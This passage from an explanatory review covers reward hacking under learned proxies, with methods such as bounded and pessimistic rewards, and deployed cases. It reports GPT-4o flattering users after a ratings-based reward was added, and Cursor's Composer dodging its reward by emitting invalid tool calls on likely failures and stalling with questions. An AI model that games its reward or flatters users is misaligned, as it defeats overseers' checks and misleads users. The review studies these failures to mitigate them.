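### Bounded rewards

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. If no answer can earn more than 1, an answer that the policy gives 1 per cent of the time adds at most 0.01 to the average. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose such a reward, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR):

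σ(f̂(answer) − f̂(reference answer)).

PAR's reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to one from the starting model. By default, PAR averages this probability over ten reference answers. An answer that scores 3 points above a reference answer gets a reward of 0.953, and one that scores 10 points above it gets 0.99995, so pushing the score to extremes adds little reward.

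PAR smooths the reward in a narrow sense. The slope of σ is at most one quarter, so PAR cuts the reward's Lipschitz constant to at most a quarter of its original value, and it makes the reward nearly flat at high scores. But σ always increases, so the order of the answers to a prompt stays the same, and best-of-n would return the same answer with or without PAR. PAR weakens the incentive to exploit the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them.

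Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy for one pass through the data, then compared its answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions. Another language model judged the answers, with a correction for their length.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| PAR | 70.8 |
| Linear rescaling between the lowest and highest reward so far | 67.0 |
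| Averaging the weights of five reward models | 60.7 |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0 |
| Squared penalty when training the reward model | 0.0 |

The linear rescaling did nearly as well as PAR, so most of PAR's benefit does not depend on the curved shape of σ. Clipping also bounds the reward but failed completely, so a bound alone is not enough. The penalty in the last row comes closest to a smoother reward model, since such penalties usually make a model's scores less extreme, but it did not help at all.

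These figures exaggerate the differences, because they come from the end of training with a very weak KL penalty. Fu and colleagues report that a stronger KL penalty also raised the win rate, and that PAR barely improves the best policy found during training. Its main benefit is that developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. PAR also made less difference to an algorithm that has no critic, a second network that learns to predict rewards. This suggests that PAR works partly by keeping large rewards from destabilising the critic.

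### The worst reward consistent with the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy on the starting policy's behaviour. They train the policy to score as high as possible under whichever of the many reward functions meeting this condition gives it the lowest score.

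Rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy. The true reward is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, the unknown part is lowest wherever the new policy has moved for reasons that the proxy does not account for. If P is the new policy's average proxy reward, its average true reward is at least

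rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Like the KL divergence, χ² measures drift from the starting policy π₀. It is the average of (π/π₀)² under π₀, minus 1. With r = 0.8, a policy with proxy reward P = 1 and χ² = 1.25 has a guaranteed reward of 0.5. A policy with P = 2 and χ² = 13 has twice the proxy reward, but its guaranteed reward is −0.2, which is worse than not training.

This method is a form of pessimism rather than smoothing, because it never changes the proxy's shape and the set of possible true rewards includes functions of any steepness. Its penalty has an advantage over the KL divergence when errors have heavy tails. In the earlier example with the tail 1/t³, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats as the errors became more extreme, while √χ², which this method penalises, rose from about 300 to 10,000.

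Liu, Sun and Zheng report that in five test environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained using an earlier method with a similar penalty. The guarantee depends on choosing r correctly, which requires some knowledge of the true reward. It also covers only behaviour that the starting policy sometimes shows, because a correlation measured on that policy doesn't limit the rewards for behaviour it never shows.

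### Flat rewards slow learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be nearly useless for training if it is too flat, meaning that its scores differ little among the answers the policy is likely to give. When the variance of these scores is low, the gradient almost vanishes and the policy hardly changes. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

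One experiment trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the true objective. One proxy kept the true ranking but compressed the differences between scores. When all the reward models were rescaled to a common range, this proxy's variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary proxies. The ordinary proxies ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own answer pairs correctly, yet the perfectly accurate proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than they did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one ordinary proxy worked better than training on the true reward itself.

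In this small group of reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one pass. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28, partly because the group included the compressed proxy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where the true reward under the ordinary proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

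Razin and colleagues' result also makes the gradient harder to use as a warning sign. A small gradient may mean that the policy has reached a flat and accurate region, but it can also mean that the reward model doesn't distinguish between the policy's answers, or that the policy gives nearly the same answer every time.

The findings of Ackermann and colleagues are compatible with this, because a reward can separate typical answers well at the start of training and still have a flat optimum at the end. PAR has roughly this shape. It is steepest where the policy's answers are as good as the starting model's, and Fu and colleagues found that versions with a small slope there learned more slowly.

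### Reward models trained to be smooth

Few studies have tried to smooth a reward model directly, and they mean different things by "smooth". *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model that scores an answer after every token, or word fragment. Its training penalises the squared difference between neighbouring scores, on the grounds that most tokens add little information. The penalty made the scores less noisy, but it can reduce accuracy at the few tokens that do matter. It smooths scores within a single answer and does not limit the difference between the scores of two similar answers.

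Label smoothing makes a reward model less certain by changing its training target. The target probability that people prefer the chosen response becomes, for instance, 90 per cent instead of 100, so that response's ideal lead in score is 2.2 instead of infinite. In *GRAM* (2025), accuracy on a benchmark unlike the training data peaked at 85.1 per cent with a smoothing strength of 0.1 and fell at higher strengths. On data like the training data, the best strength was only about 0.01. These are test accuracies, so they don't show whether the smoothed model would be harder for a policy to exploit. *RRPO* (2025) uses label smoothing to counter exploitation in emotional speech synthesis, but combines it with two other changes to the reward model's training.

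The closest attempt to smooth a reward with respect to its input comes from image generation. *NormGuard* (2026) describes RSA-FT, a method based on the view that sharp reward landscapes cause exploitation. RSA-FT flattens these landscapes with respect to both the image and the model's weights, so its results can't be credited to input smoothness alone.

No published experiment on text appears to have limited how much a reward model's score can change between similar answers and then measured the exploitation gap. One difficulty is deciding which answers are similar. "Take the tablets with food" and "Do not take the tablets with food" differ by two words but may deserve very different scores, so a strict limit on the change per word would make the model misscore at least one of them. Measuring distance in a model's internal representation avoids this only if the representation places the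 two sentences far apart.

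## What deployed systems show

Researchers can choose the true objective in an experiment, but developers of a real product learn the true outcome only from their users or from later stages of production. Deployed systems can show whether a company's ordinary tests miss a proxy's errors. None of the developers discussed here compared proxies that differed only in smoothness, so these cases can't show whether a smoother proxy would have helped. They are also a poor guide to how often exploitation happens, since companies tend to explain failures that users have already noticed.

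### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

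OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned these ratings into a reward, but an answer written during training has no rating yet, so a model fitted to past ratings presumably predicted one.

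OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To illustrate how that can happen with invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8.

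| Weight of the ratings in the reward | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.750 | 0.700 |
| 55 per cent | 0.725 | 0.710 |
| 60 per cent | 0.700 | 0.720 |

If one change adds five percentage points to the weight of the ratings, the honest answer still scores higher, but two such changes together make the flattering answer score higher. Training then pushes the model towards flattery.

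The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI had no launch test for it and had not explicitly flagged it to the testers. The company released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

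The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. If users rate flattery highly, it will score well on both. The signal may therefore have predicted ratings quite accurately, and most of the error may have come from the difference between what users rate highly and what is good for them. Smoothing a model of the ratings would not obviously reduce that difference.

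OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give early feedback.

### Goblins

A later case had milder effects, but OpenAI traced its cause more precisely. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since GPT-5.1's launch.

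The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

To find the cause, OpenAI checked whether answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins earned higher rewards than other answers to the same training task. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI does not say whether this reward came from a model fitted to past data, so it may not be a learned proxy in the strict sense.

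The error recurred across many prompts, so the model learned a general habit that also appeared in answers the Nerdy reward never scored. As creature words became more common in answers with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI had also used its models' answers as examples for later training, which probably reinforced the habit.

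OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and employees noticed mentions of goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions.

### Rewards from live users

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model with a reward based on how real users respond, so the proxy is at least partly measured directly rather than predicted. Composer still learned to get around this reward. It reads files and runs programs by issuing commands known as tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

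The broken calls probably became relatively more common because training made other failed responses less likely but never penalised these calls. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made.

Training Cursor's Composer on live users also brought improvements. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, the share of Composer's edits that persisted in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Unlike offline optimisation, this fast cycle keeps producing new evidence about the model's latest behaviour. But the two measures are close to the reward itself, so they could miss harm that users notice only later.

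### Chip placement and the wirelength formula

In chip design, engineers can check a proxy against a much fuller evaluation. A placer positions a chip's macros (large ready-made blocks such as memories) and standard cells (small logic elements). Other software then builds the network that distributes the clock signal and routes the wires. Engineers can get reliable figures for power, speed and area only after these steps.

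Most placers minimise half-perimeter wirelength instead. For each group of pins that must be connected, this is

(largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y),

and the placer adds up the results for all groups. For pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. This is a fixed formula and not a learned model, even when the placer that minimises it is a neural network.

The formula is convex in the pin positions and has a limited slope, two properties that people hope to give a learned proxy, but neither makes it a good guide to a chip's speed. It is convex because the largest of several coordinates is a convex function of them and the smallest is a concave one. Its slope is limited because moving a pin sideways by one unit changes the estimate for its group by at most one unit.

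Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the 2022 conjecture, introduced a test called ChiPBench in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*. They ran six AI placers on 20 circuits and took the layouts through to the final design. They found the results unsatisfactory and pointed to neglected factors such as a regular layout and the flow of data through the circuit. Chen and Han (2026) report in *PPAPlace* that all six placers did worse than Hier-RTLMP, a conventional placer that takes the circuit's hierarchy and data flow into account.

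ChiPBench measured speed partly by worst slack, the margin by which the slowest signal meets its deadline (negative if it misses). The correlation between macro wirelength and worst slack was −0.08, so wirelength accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Wirelength was therefore a poor measure of speed from the start, unlike a proxy that is accurate on past data and fails only under optimisation.

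Chen and Han studied how far into the design process one has to go to get a useful estimate. They produced 20 placements for each of ten circuits by changing the settings of Hier-RTLMP, and ran all 200 through the full process. The table shows how well the ranking at each stage matched the final ranking by worst slack, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Estimate | Average rank correlation | Hours per placement |
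|---|---|---|
| Wirelength formula | −0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Timing analysis before the clock network is built | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing after the clock network is built | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing, which plans rough wire paths | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing, the final result | 1 | 3.7 |

Timing analysis run before the clock network is built barely predicts the final ranking, although it measures the right quantity. After global routing, the estimate is good on all ten circuits, with correlations of at least 0.78, and takes about a twentieth as long as the full process.

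Some researchers still defend wirelength as a proxy. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) describes it as closely correlated with timing and power. *See it to Place it* (2026) argues that it directly targets the physical causes of delay, and that final figures reflect both the quality of the placement and choices made in later steps. Many public test circuits also lack the data needed to calculate final timing and power.

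The two views may be partly compatible. All 200 placements in Chen and Han's study came from one competent placer, so none is likely to have had absurdly long wires. Wirelength may separate bad placements from reasonable ones and still be useless for choosing among the reasonable ones, where most of an optimiser's search takes place. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) adds that the macro positions with the shortest estimated wires can force the real wires to take detours. The paper's placer never minimised wirelength, yet routed wirelength improved.

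### A learned proxy that held up

A fair selection should include successes, ideally from manufactured and measured chips. The best-known candidate is AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement-learning placer, but Chen and Han note that its reproducibility remains debated. Their own system provides clearer evidence, although its results come from design software rather than finished chips.

Chen and Han trained a neural network on 5,000 placements of ten circuits to predict timing after global routing. They then used the network's gradient to move the blocks and cells of five other circuits, and measured timing after detailed routing. The table gives timing violations relative to Hier-RTLMP (lower is better). DREAMPlace is a placer that uses gradient descent to minimise wirelength and crowding.

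| | Worst violation | Total violations |
|---|---|---|
| Hier-RTLMP | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DREAMPlace alone | 1.61 | 1.92 |
| DREAMPlace, then 30 steps on the learned proxy | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| DREAMPlace with the learned proxy in its objective | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| The same, then 30 steps on the learned proxy | 0.78 | 0.49 |

The full method beat Hier-RTLMP on both measures for all five circuits, three of which were related to circuits in the training data. The improvements were smaller but still substantial on the two circuits from an unfamiliar family, at 15 per cent for the worst violation and 38 per cent for the total.

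The proxy achieved this even though its slope pointed only roughly in the right direction. Chen and Han shifted placements in 100 random directions per circuit and compared the true changes in timing with the proxy's slope. For worst slack, the cosine similarity averaged 0.53, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With an error that large, Qian and colleagues' guarantee for accurate slopes would be almost useless, even if the objective were convex. In practice, a direction better than chance was enough for a limited number of steps.

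The optimiser exploited the proxy when the search went further. On one circuit, the true worst violation fell from 0.82 to 0.76 of the Hier-RTLMP value over 20 steps, and the proxy tracked it closely. After step 22 the true violation rose again, which Chen and Han attribute to the placement leaving the region covered by the training data. Giving the proxy too much weight in DREAMPlace's objective had a similar effect. On the same circuit, raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the worst violation from 0.92 to 0.82, but a weight of 0.05 brought it back to 0.90.

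Several restraints kept the optimiser from going too far. The proxy entered DREAMPlace's objective only after 200 steps, when the placement resembled the training data, and its weight rose gradually. The objective also included wirelength and crowding. The final refinement stopped after 30 steps and kept the placement with the best predicted timing, though choosing the placement this way offers little protection by itself because it relies on the proxy's own predictions. Chen and Han also chose the proxy's weight and the number of steps using true results from one of the five test circuits, which a designer working offline could not do.

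Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EGGPlacer*, report another success with a learned proxy, this time for temperature. A diffusion model generates the placement in stages. At each stage, a fitted model predicts how hot every macro will get, and these predictions help steer the next stage. A separate thermal simulator evaluates the finished design. On 20 ChiPBench circuits, *EGGPlacer* had the lowest average peak temperature and the shortest routed wires of the methods tested. The system reduces the influence of the temperature predictions when blocks overlap or when cooling the chip would conflict with a valid layout.
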